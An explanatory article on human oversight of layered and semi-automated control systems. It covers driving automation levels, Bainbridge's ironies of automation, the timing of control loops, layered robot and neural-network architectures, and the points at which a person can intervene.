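# Human oversight of layered and semi-automated control systems: attention, complacency and intervention

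## What does it mean to oversee an automated control system?

A person who oversees an automated control system watches it do the moment-to-moment work, adjusts it and steps in when it fails. Pilots oversee autopilots in this way, and control-room operators oversee refineries and power stations. The most familiar example is a driver on a motorway who sets the cruise control to 70 mph and switches on lane centring. The car then steers and keeps its own speed, but the driver is still responsible for all of the driving.

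*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such system, Ford's BlueCruise, in detail. BlueCruise includes adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. This is a control loop, a cycle in which a controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target, which engineers call a setpoint, and acts to reduce the difference. Here the controller measures the car's speed, compares it with the 70 mph set by the driver, and adjusts the power or brakes. A second loop controls the car's position between the lane lines, with the middle of the lane as its setpoint.

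Both loops sit at the bottom of a hierarchy. Each level, or layer, takes commands from the one above and sends commands to the one below. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving into operational functions (steering, accelerating, braking), tactical ones (planning manoeuvres, responding to other traffic) and strategic ones (deciding whether, when and where to travel). Industrial plants have a similar hierarchy, and there too each level works on a longer time horizon than the one below it, according to *Supervisory Control*, an overview from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body.

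A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to inputs and events. BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. In hands-required mode, a visual warning appears when the car has detected no steering input for 15 seconds. In hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped highways, the driver can let go of the wheel, and the car relies on a camera that tracks the driver's gaze. The camera is part of the driver monitoring system, the sensors and software that estimate whether a driver is attentive and issue alerts when the driver is not. If the driver presses the accelerator in hands-free mode and passes 80 mph, the car switches to hands-required mode, even though the driver hasn't touched any mode control. Keeping both hands off the wheel, which was allowed a moment earlier, now leads to a warning after 15 seconds.

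### The supervisor's tasks

The general name for the driver's position is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automatic controllers, monitors them and intervenes when needed. The term rests on an analogy with managing people, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) spell out in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, their report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. A boss gives general directives, and staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the boss has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. In the strict sense, the computer has to close a control loop of its own, acting on new information with only blanket authorisation from the person, but it can be a simple system. In their simplest example, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the closing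 doors.

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT mechanical engineer who chaired the workshop, broke the supervisor's work into five tasks:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should control, and when to shut it down.
2. Instruct: program that plan into the computer.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation, and adjust setpoints by hand while it continues.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency manually.
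5. Learn: draw from the experience whatever will improve the next plan.

The motorway driver plans by deciding to use the system on this stretch of road, and instructs it with a couple of button presses. Monitoring takes up nearly all the remaining time. The tasks also run at different speeds. The supervisor cycles between watching and adjusting with little or no delay, returns to instructing after an intervention at a longer interval, and applies what they have learned to planning only over the long run.

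The boundary between monitoring and intervening is less clear than the list suggests. An intervention is any act by which a person corrects, overrides or stops an automatic controller, but a driver who lowers the set speed on seeing brake lights far ahead could be said to be monitoring or intervening. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) places a separate step between the two, in which the supervisor must discover that the automation has failed or finished. A later version of the list, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), has "diagnosing" at the same point.

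Sheridan and Hennessy observe that in a layered control system, activity at other levels tends to be hidden from anyone looking at just one. This is efficient while everything works, since a driver doesn't want to know about every small steering correction. But when something goes wrong, it makes it very difficult for the supervisor to work out what state the system is in.

### The levels of driving automation

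How much a driver has to supervise depends on the system, and SAE's six-level scale is the usual way to describe it.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times |
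| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nothing, while the system is engaged |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving, everywhere | Nothing |

Adaptive cruise control on its own is Level 1. BlueCruise, which adds steering, is Level 2 in both its hands-on and hands-free modes. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not responded enough, does not count towards a level because it acts only for a moment.

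The most important boundary for oversight is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system automates the innermost layer of driving, steering and speed control, and has a limited ability to detect and respond to objects. A Level 3 system also takes on the tactical layer, including complete responsibility for detecting what is on the road. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the human's job as "You drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request" at Level 3.

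Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, insisted in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that there is no level in between, such as the "Level 2-Plus" that some suppliers advertise. If a system usually drives well but occasionally makes mistakes that a person must catch, that person is still the driver and must be ready to take over with or without notice.

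A Level 3 driver usually gets notice before having to take over. The system issues a request and, under the SAE standard, can keep driving for "at least several seconds" afterwards. Before the request, the driver may be reading or answering email, if the manufacturer permits it. In rare cases, such as a mechanical failure unrelated to the automation, the driver may have to take over without any request, according to *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association.

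SAE defines its levels of driving automation by the role the design expects of each party, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control engaged still has the role of driver, in the standard's words, "even while s/he is neglecting it." That is a sensible way to write a standard, but it leaves open whether people can perform the role. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3*, complain that the terminology takes no account of the human factors involved in getting a driver safely back into control.

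### The steps of an intervention

Suppose a broken-down car comes into view 150 metres ahead in the driver's lane. At 70 mph the driver's car covers about 31 metres per second, so it would reach the broken-down car in a little under five seconds. Hard braking on a dry road (say 7 metres per second squared) takes about 70 metres. If the driver means to stop rather than swerve, that leaves 80 metres, or roughly two and a half seconds, in which to start braking. This is the time budget, the time between the first sign that intervention is needed and the last moment at which it can succeed.

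In those two and a half seconds, the driver has to notice the car, understand that it is stationary and that the automation is not dealing with it, choose between braking and steering, and act, which may mean moving a foot that has been resting on the floor. The machine then has to respond. Brakes take time to build up force, and an automatic controller may resist or cancel an input, or hand over only part of the task. A delay at any step leaves less time for the rest. An intervention that puts the person back in direct control is called a takeover.

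Three human problems recur in accounts of failed oversight, and they affect different steps in the process. Distraction is attention drawn from the supervised task to something else by eye, hand or thought. It mainly delays noticing, though a hand holding a phone delays acting as well. Complacency also delays noticing, but it begins much earlier, because the person has come to monitor the automation less often than its possible failures require. Automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its supervisor did not expect or fails to do something expected. It disrupts understanding and deciding, so even a driver looking straight at the hazard may lose time waiting for the car to brake.

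BlueCruise illustrates that last problem. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges. The NTSB notes that the owner's manual does not specifically mention this limitation. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly behind moving traffic all afternoon has good reason to expect it to slow for a stationary vehicle too.

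The three can be separated in theory but tend to occur together in driving. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention, which is also roughly how distraction starts.

At Level 3 the sequence begins differently, because the system detects the problem first and the driver only has to notice its request to take over. Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Automated driving at Level 3"), points out that this assumes the driver will perceive the request without delay, grasp the situation accurately and then take control. A driver might miss the request, or might hear it and still be working out what to do when the time expires. If the system then switches off, nobody is controlling the car. The SAE standard describes one safeguard, a controlled stop in the car's own path, but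 a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of these worries predate self-driving cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the classic case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She starts from the attitude of the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and would like to do without them. But automation removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, but they tend to include hard ones, such as handling abnormal and badly understood situations.

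It also removes the things that made the hard parts manageable. Bainbridge names several.

The most obvious thing an operator needs in order to take over from an automated system is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

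Operators also lose their knowledge of how the process behaves, since it develops through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would never acquire.

An overseer also needs to know what the system is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from automation gets no such preparation and has to act on minimal information.

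Bainbridge considered monitoring close to a contradiction. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the source they are watching. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault also hides it, so the trend may become visible only once it is beyond control.

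Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that operator.

Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but it rests mostly on reasoning from a handful of earlier studies. Some of the findings she cites suggest that relief from routine work can help as well as harm. In one experiment, pilots reported planning more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator.

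Cars also differ from chemical plants in some respects. Most drivers still drive by hand on part of every trip, which should slow the loss of skill, and a motorway gives them far more to look at than a panel of steady dials. But an operator can sometimes leave a plant alone for several minutes while working out what has happened, whereas the driver in the example above had two and a half seconds. If Bainbridge's reasoning applies to cars, people should watch a car less closely the longer it has driven without error, and they should respond less well when they take over after a spell of automation than if they had been driving all along. Researchers can test these predictions separately, and one could hold without the other.

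## How do fast and slow layers divide the work of control?

The simplest way to automate a car or a robot is to have one program build a picture of the world from its sensors, work out a plan and carry it out. Most robot builders worked this way until about 1985, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a history from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The results were poor. Planning takes time, and the world can change before the plan is ready. If one step turned out differently from what the planner had assumed, the robot carried on with the remaining steps anyway. Researchers called this "running researcher syndrome", after the person who had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

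The delay is more dangerous in a car. If the program needs half a second to revise its plan, a car at 70 mph travels about 16 metres before it can respond to anything new.

Gat accepts that a fast enough planner would remove the problem. But choosing a route takes far more computation than keeping a car in its lane, and only lane-keeping has to happen many times a second. The usual solution is to put the two jobs in separate layers, each running at its own speed.

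### What a layer does

Poole and Mackworth define a layer by its inputs and outputs in *Hierarchical Control*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. A layer's inputs at each moment are its own memory (its "belief state"), reports from the layer below (percepts), and commands from the layer above. A separate function produces each of its three corresponding outputs.

Write S for the set of possible belief states, P for percepts and C for commands, with a small l for the lower layer and a small h for the higher one. The functions are:

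- **remember**: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → S. This updates the layer's memory.
- **command**: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → Cₗ. This produces the command for the layer below.
- **tell**: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → Pₕ. This produces the report for the layer above.

All three use the same information: what the layer has stored, what has just come up from below and what has just come down from above. For each layer, everything beneath it works like a body that accepts commands and sends back sensations.

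One worked example is a delivery robot with three control layers. It moves at a constant speed, cannot stop, and can only go straight or turn left or right along a fixed arc. A single whisker, pointing 30 degrees right of straight ahead, detects obstacles by touch. The robot has no map, and the obstacles can move.

The top layer holds the plan, which is a list of named places: o109, storage, o109 again, then o103. It takes the first name, looks up the coordinates, and sends them to the middle layer with a timeout of 200 steps. The middle layer stores the target and the number of steps left (remember). It then picks a steering command at every step (command):

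1. If the whisker is touching something, steer left.
2. Otherwise, if the target is within 11 degrees of straight ahead, go straight.
3. Otherwise, steer towards the target.

After each step, the middle layer subtracts one from the number of steps remaining. It stops when the robot is close enough to the target or no steps remain. It then reports to the top layer whether "arrived" is true or false (tell). The bottom layer turns the steering commands into wheel movements and sends back the robot's position, its heading and the state of the whisker.

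Only the top layer uses place names, and the bottom layer works only with left, right and straight. Each program is short because it handles only a small part of the problem. If a trolley is in the corridor, the middle layer steers around it with a series of left turns, and the top layer receives no information about it.

### Why the layers need different speeds

When the job is split between two controllers, they can work against each other. In a simplified example, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another that drives at a constant speed. An outer loop measures the gap and sets a target speed, and an inner loop adjusts the power and brakes to reach it.

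Let e be the number of metres by which the gap is too long, and u the amount by which the car is going faster than the one ahead. Three equations describe the system:

- The gap shrinks at a rate equal to the speed difference: e′ = −u. Engineers call this an integrating process, because the gap adds up the speed difference over time.
- The outer loop asks for a speed difference in proportion to the error: u_target = e/T. T is the outer loop's time constant, and a smaller T means a more aggressive controller.
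- The inner loop brings the actual speed difference towards the target with time constant t: t·u′ = u_target − u. After t seconds it has covered 63% of the distance to a fixed target.

Putting the first two into the third gives a single equation for the gap:

tT·e″ + T·e′ + e = 0

The standard equation for a damped oscillation is e″ + 2ζω·e′ + ω²·e = 0, where ω sets how fast it swings and ζ (zeta) is the damping. Dividing the gap equation by tT and matching the terms gives ω² = 1/(tT) and 2ζω = 1/t, and therefore:

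ζ = ½√(T/t)

The damping ratio ζ depends only on how many times slower the outer loop is than the inner one. If ζ is below 1, the gap overshoots by a fraction exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) and then swings back. There is no overshoot if ζ is 1, which is called critical damping, or higher.

Suppose the inner loop has a time constant of 2 seconds, and the car starts 10 metres too far behind the car ahead, travelling at the same speed.

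| T/t | T | Damping ζ | What the gap does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 0.5 | Overshoots by 16%, leaving the car 1.6 m too close after about 7 s, then swings back |
| 4 | 8 s | 1 | Closes without overshoot, to within half a metre after about 19 s |
| 10 | 20 s | 1.58 | Closes without overshoot, to within half a metre after about 55 s |

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023), a review of industrial practice, derives the same condition, that T/t must be at least 4 to avoid oscillation. It also gives a simpler reason. After four of its own time constants, the inner loop has covered 98.2% of the distance to its target, so it has nearly settled before the outer loop changes that target. Skogestad's rule of thumb is a ratio between 4 and 10, preferably 10.

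This rule is stricter than the equation alone requires, which leaves a margin for delays in real sensors and actuators, which the equation omits, and for changes in t, which it treats as constant. In the equation, even a ratio of 3 produces an overshoot of less than half a percent. But if a heavy trailer makes the inner loop half as quick, a ratio of 4 becomes 2 and the gap overshoots by about 4%, while a ratio of 10 becomes 5 and still produces no overshoot.

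The wider margin slows the upper layers, as the last row of the table shows, and the delay multiplies with every layer. In a stack of five layers, each ten times slower than the one below, the top layer is 10,000 times slower than the bottom one. Designers therefore often settle for a ratio below 10. *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026) describes an inner loop for fan speed that is at least five times faster than the outer loop for airflow.

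### The layers of a plant and of a car

In a process plant, setpoints connect the layers. At the bottom, a loop adjusts a valve to hold a flow, pressure or temperature at its setpoint, typically within seconds. A supervisory layer changes those setpoints over minutes to keep a whole unit, such as a distillation column, on target. Above that, an optimisation layer may recalculate the unit's targets every few hours from the prices of feed, energy and product. At the top, the production schedule covers days or weeks.

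A control.com textbook page on supervisory control gives the example of a furnace for tempering metal. One controller holds the furnace at its setpoint, while a supervisory computer raises and lowers that setpoint on a timetable that depends on the metal. Before the computer took over, an operator had to change the setpoint by hand repeatedly during each cycle.

Someone also has to choose which quantity to pass down as a setpoint. Skogestad compares this to a marathon runner who wants the best possible time and could hold either speed or heart rate steady. Heart rate is the better target because its ideal value changes much less on a hill than the ideal speed does.

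People often do the work of a plant's upper control layers. According to Skogestad, most plants have no automatic optimisation layer, so staff optimise the plant themselves or engineers build some of the optimisation into the layer below. In lecture slides, Skogestad places a manager at the top, then a process engineer, then an operator who shares the next levels with software, and notes that manual control is still common.

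Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff (2004), in *RCS*, divide the task of driving a car on an ordinary road in a similar way. RCS, or Real-time Control System, is a design for layered controllers that James Albus and others developed at NIST, the US standards institute. The top layer's command is to go to a destination. The layers below turn this into stretches of road and turnings, then driving behaviours such as passing the vehicle in front, then single manoeuvres, and finally steering and speed.

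Passing another vehicle takes several of these manoeuvres: changing to the left lane, following it until clear of the other vehicle, then changing back to the right. The behaviour layer first has to check that passing is legal and safe. This requires information that the steering layer does not need, about oncoming traffic, junctions, bridges, tunnels, railway crossings and hills that block the view.

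*4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Albus, 2002) gives the speed of each level for an off-road army vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second.

| Level | What it plans | New output every | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | Signals to the actuators | 5 ms | 50 ms |
| Primitive | Steering and speed | 50 ms | 0.5 s |
| Subsystem | A path clear of obstacles | 0.5 s | 5 s |
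| Vehicle | Tasks involving particular objects | 5 s | About 1 min |
| Section | Tasks involving things nearby | Longer still | 10 min |

Each level is about ten times slower than the one below, at the cautious end of Skogestad's range. The army's test vehicles had only the bottom three levels more or less complete, yet they regularly crossed more than a kilometre of woods, fields and dirt tracks without human intervention. Because the higher levels were missing, people had to supply the mission, much as a driver using partial automation still chooses the route and most of the manoeuvres.

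### Who may overrule whom

Designers agree more about the layers' speeds than about their authority. RCS follows a military chain of command, in which each layer receives commands only from the layer directly above it and sends them only to those directly below. Information can travel between any two layers, but a route planner cannot bypass the layers in between to apply the brakes. A human operator can enter a command at any level. Each layer also runs its own feedback loop, so it can react to an emergency without waiting for a command.

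Several groups of robot builders arrived at three-tier architectures more or less independently around 1990. These architectures have a controller, a sequencer and a deliberator. The controller runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall. The sequencer chooses which behaviour to run and supplies its settings, and the deliberator does slow work such as searching for a route. In an architecture called 3T, the deliberator makes a plan and the sequencer carries it out. In ATLANTIS, Gat's design, the sequencer is in charge and calls the deliberator when it needs a result.

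Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, shows how these layers can share a decision. Its controller always ran a safety routine that stopped the robot when an obstacle came too close, regardless of the sequencer's instructions. The controller also steered around obstacles on the left or right. But when an obstacle was directly ahead, the controller had no information about which side to choose, so the sequencer chose. Alfred was the only robot to finish the event that required finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it.

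The third design lets higher layers replace what lower ones are doing. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, starts with a complete robot that can only avoid contact with objects. A second layer makes it wander, a third makes it explore, and so on. To take control, a higher layer substitutes its own signals for those inside the layer below, which keeps running as before. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture. It helps with safety because, if a higher layer is too slow to produce a result, the lower layer's output goes through and the robot still acts sensibly.

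Early subsumption robots moved around the laboratory while older robots were still planning. But Gat reports that there is no record of the most ambitious one, a soda-can collector called Herbert, ever completing its task without a mistake. Gat also quotes two engineers, Hartley and Pipitone, who tried the approach and found that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to the bottom layer could force a redesign of every layer above it. They also objected that "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels."

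Automatic emergency braking supports that objection. It is a much simpler function than route planning or lane changing, but it has to override them when a collision is imminent. But a car whose route planner has failed should still stay in its lane, as it would under Brooks's arrangement. A sensible design needs both properties, and Alfred had a version of each, with a low-level safety routine that could stop the robot and ordinary steering that kept working without input from higher layers.

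### Slow and fast neural networks

Since 2025, robot makers have been building the same division into neural networks. They start from the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Larger models interpret instructions better but take longer to run, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime, which was also the problem with the central planner.

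*Helix*, which the US robot maker Figure released in February 2025, uses two networks. The slow one has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. The fast one has 80 million parameters and moves the robot's upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* described a third network below these two, with 10 million parameters, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure reports that a robot using all three networks unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help.

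*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared such a split with the ordinary arrangement, in which every new set of movements has to wait for the large model to finish. In simulation, increasing that model from 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters slowed the ordinary system from 9.7 updates a second to 4.1, while the split system stayed at 20. The split system also succeeded more often at every model size, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. On a real humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down, the split system succeeded in 23 of 24 trials and the ordinary one in 16 of 24. This was a small test of one kind of task, but the gap is wider than chance would usually produce.

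These robots handled household objects at arm's length. A car at 70 mph would travel 7.6 metres between updates at the slower rate and 1.6 metres at the faster one.

Because control is split, the fast network combines a current image with an older interpretation of the scene from the slow network. Wang and colleagues reduce the harm from this stale information by training the fast network on deliberately mismatched pairs, with an older image for the slow network and the current one for the fast. Figure also builds a delay into its training.

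*UniFS* (2026), which proposes a more unified design, puts typical rates at 1 to 5 updates a second for the slow part and 20 to 50 for the fast part. According to the paper, a large difference lets the robot's actions drift away from the current situation, while a small one loses most of the gain in speed. Published designs differ widely in this respect. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), the slow part runs at about 10 updates a second and the fast part at about 20. *LaST0* (2026) runs its slow part only at widely spaced moments, while the fast part acts at every step.

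Skogestad's rule, which a ratio of two would break, does not apply directly here because it concerns how quickly two feedback loops settle, whereas these figures are for how often a network produces an output. The fast network also receives its own view of the scene, so it can correct some errors before new guidance arrives.

The benefit of splitting control into layers also depends on hardware. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates that, on a computer small enough to fit in a robot, the split makes control 1.46 times faster if the slow part is limited to 5 runs a second. With a data-centre chip at the other end of a 5G link, the large model needs only 1.9 milliseconds, and the speedup shrinks to 1.06 times. The case for separate layers weakens as slow reasoning gets faster, which is consistent with Gat's remark about fast planners.

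### What the top layer cannot see

In the delivery robot's code, the hidden activity that Sheridan and Hennessy described can conceal a failure. Suppose boxes block the way to storage. The middle layer turns left at every touch until its 200 steps run out, then reports that "arrived" is false. The top layer never checks that report, so it crosses storage off the list and sends the robot to o109, just as it would after a successful visit. Anyone watching the list would see a normal delivery round. One more line of code would fix this, but a programmer has to anticipate this failure and every other one.

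Some faults do reach the top layer, but in a form that suggests the wrong cause. Take a tank whose outer loop controls the level and whose inner loop, four times as fast, controls the flow through a valve. If the valve becomes sticky and the inner loop slows to a quarter of its old speed, the ratio between the loops' speeds falls from 4 to 1 and the level starts to overshoot by 16%. The operator sees the level swing up and down, but nothing in that reading points to the valve. The obvious response is to adjust the level controller, even though the fault is in the flow loop.

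A lower layer can also send a false report to the layers above it. The laser sensors on the army's test vehicles could not penetrate dust or smoke, so the vehicles treated a cloud of dust as a solid obstacle, and the higher layers could not distinguish the two.

Gat's remedy is to have the lower layers detect their own failures. Designers can't build a behaviour that never fails on a real robot, so they try to make it always detect when it has failed, which lets a higher layer respond. Alfred followed walls by sonar, which sometimes gave false readings when the sound bounced away at an angle. The controller ignored readings that suddenly became much longer, and it stopped the robot after more than two metres of travel without a valid one. This works for failures that the designer has foreseen, but the dust cloud would have passed such a test because the sensor readings looked like those from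 a real obstacle.

People also need different reports from those a higher layer of software needs. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) describes three-tier software that ran air and water recycling systems at NASA's Johnson Space Center. During a year-long test of the water system, an engineer checked on it three or four times a day, often from an office. The tiers exchanged all the information they needed to run the equipment, but the engineer could not quickly tell from it what had happened since the last check. The team had to write separate software to collect trends, faults and the intended and actual effects of each action. They also recommended translating names, since the control software might use "v0102" for what an engineer would call "the blower valve".

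Neural networks make that translation harder. The top layer's goal in the delivery robot is a place name that anyone can read, whereas in Helix the slow network sends the fast one a list of numbers that the two networks learned to use during training. The fast network also outputs an estimate of the percentage of the task completed, which serves roughly the same purpose as the "arrived" signal. But when someone tells the robot to "pick up the desert item", a supervisor cannot tell from the list of numbers whether the target is the toy cactus or something else on the table.

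## Where in the hierarchy can a person steer, and whose command wins?

A supervisor who realises that a robot is reaching for the wrong object still has to stop or redirect it. Which layers the supervisor can usefully control depends largely on how quickly they respond.

### The person as a slow controller

Take a driver who keeps a car in the middle of its lane by hand. Let e be the car's distance from the middle, in metres. The driver points the car slightly left or right, and the car drifts sideways at a steady rate, so this is another integrating process, like the gap in the car-following example. The driver steers back in proportion to the error, but acts on the error as it was d seconds ago:

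e′(t) = −K·e(t − d)

K is the gain, or how strongly the driver reacts. With a gain of 0.5 per second, a driver who sees the car 1 metre off centre brings it back at half a metre per second.

Without a delay, the error would always die out. With one, the driver is still correcting after the car has crossed the middle, and a strong enough reaction makes each swing bigger than the last. The boundary is a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, e = sin(ωt):

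1. The left side of the equation becomes ω·cos(ωt).
2. The right side becomes −K·sin(ωt − ωd), which expands to −K·cos(ωd)·sin(ωt) + K·sin(ωd)·cos(ωt).
3. The two sides match at every moment only if cos(ωd) = 0 and ω = K·sin(ωd).
4. The smallest solution is ωd = π/2, which makes ω equal to K. The boundary is therefore Kd = π/2.

The car settles only if Kd is below π/2, or about 1.57. A driver who takes twice as long to respond has to react half as strongly.

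*Adaptive Control* (2024), an engineering textbook, gives a general rule that leads to the same limit. The longest delay a loop can tolerate is its phase margin divided by its crossover frequency. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a correction is as large as the error that caused it. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at that frequency before it oscillates indefinitely. In the lane example, the crossover frequency is K and the margin without any delay is 90 degrees (π/2), so the longest delay is π/2 divided by K.

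Designers keep a loop below that limit, commonly by leaving 45 degrees of phase in reserve, which means Kd = π/4. Dividing K by 2π converts it to cycles per second and gives a usable bandwidth of 1/(8d).

| Delay | Highest stable gain | Gain with 45° in reserve | Usable bandwidth | Time for one full swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 5.2 per second | 2.6 per second | 0.42 Hz | 2.4 s |
| 2 s | 0.79 per second | 0.39 per second | 0.06 Hz | 16 s |

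The bandwidth is an outer limit on the disturbances a driver can correct. If a disturbance pushes the car from side to side at a tenth of the bandwidth, the driver's corrections reduce the movement to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. At the bandwidth, they make it 31% larger.

The shorter delay is roughly that of an attentive person with both hands on the wheel. *Fractional Order Modeling of Human Operator Behavior with Second Order Controlled Plant* (2016) puts the operator's own time delay at about 0.16 seconds in a manual tracking task. Muscles and machinery add some more. The 2-second delay represents someone who has to look up and work out what is happening, but it is only an illustration, since measured takeover times vary widely.

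Most machines are more complicated than the lane example, but the result carries over well because people adapt to what they are controlling. The "crossover model" of a pilot is named after Duane McRuer, who wrote the NATO monograph *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* with Ezra Krendel. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) uses the crossover model as the target for a simulated pilot. Near the crossover frequency, the pilot and aircraft together behave like a gain, an integrator and a delay, as in the equation above. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) cautions that such models describe what operators do but explain little of the psychology behind it.

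The calculation also covers only errors that the person could not foresee, such as those caused by a gust of wind. A driver who sees a bend 100 metres away can start turning in time despite a slow response.

An attentive driver can steer, hold a speed and keep a gap to the car ahead manually, but no driver can control the slip of a braking wheel, which anti-lock brakes adjust several times a second. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react can't reliably stay in the lane. At 70 mph, a car pointing one degree off course drifts 1.1 metres sideways in that time, and a 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.7-metre lane has only 0.9 metres to spare on each side.

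The same person has plenty of time to change a set speed. By Skogestad's rule, adjustments to the target of a speed loop with a 2-second time constant should be made on a scale of 8 to 20 seconds. With a 45-degree phase margin, this slow person's time constant (1/K) is about 2.5 seconds, which is much shorter than that. A supervisor who has looked away can therefore still set goals for the car, but has to leave the steering to an automatic loop.

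### Five places to intervene

RCS, the layered design from NIST, lets a person give commands at any level. Huang, in *An Operator Experience with a Hierarchical Real-Time Control System (RCS)*, describes how this would work on a nuclear submarine. Every controller has its own operator interface, from the one that runs the mission down to those for the clutch and the rudder. In a car, the equivalent commands range from setting the destination to pressing the pedals.

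The highest level at which a person can steer is the goal. A passenger who changes the destination leaves every driving decision to the layers below, and if the passenger does so several seconds late, the car will at most miss a turning.

The setpoint is the next level down. Lowering the set speed from 70 to 60 mph changes the loop's target while the loop keeps running. This is a gentle way to intervene, but it works only if the loop is working properly. If the car hasn't responded to a stationary lorry, a driver who only lowers the set speed to 60 will still reach the lorry at 60 mph.

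The supervisor may also choose a manoeuvre. In some cars, the driver flicks the indicator and the car changes lanes. On Huang's submarine, changes in the water's saltiness near a coast could prevent the depth controller from holding the submarine's depth. The display then offered options, and the operator picked one.

Direct actuation means turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. In Huang's example, a submarine is about to hit an ice keel, a ridge of ice hanging below the surface, and the helm operator must be able to enter an emergency turn. Direct actuation is the only entry point that gives the person control of the fast loop, so it is where the 0.3-second driver and the 2-second driver differ most.

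The last is the stop, which requires the least knowledge because the person doesn't have to decide what the machine should do instead. Gat's colleagues relied on it when they chased robots to press the emergency stop. But not every machine is safe when stationary. In Huang's scenario, an oil fire forces the submarine's crew to stop the main propeller shaft. The officer in charge then orders "ahead two thirds" on the emergency motor, because the submarine needs some speed to control its depth and steering.

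A person with access to a layer may have only limited authority over it. Huang lists five degrees of involvement: monitoring, responding to the system's requests, issuing new commands, overriding by hand and reconfiguring the system. The submarine's propulsion operator worked at the bottom of the hierarchy, directly on the machinery, but could only respond to requests. When the display showed a request to change to the emergency motor, the operator waited for the turbine to slow to zero, disengaged one shaft, engaged the other and clicked a button to report completion.

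Huang also suggests that a designer might bar intervention during a safety-related task. The submarine project tested permissions that depended on the controller and left those that depended on the task for later research. Task-dependent permissions are harder because the designer must decide in advance when a person's judgement is worse than the machine's.

### Sharing control and trading it

There are two basic ways to combine a person and an automatic controller. In shared control, both act on the same control at the same time, and the stronger push prevails. If lane centring turns the steering wheel to the left with a torque of 3 newton-metres and the driver turns it to the right with 4, the wheel receives a net 1 newton-metre to the right, and the driver can feel the disagreement. In traded control, the person and the controller take turns, so they need a rule for switching.

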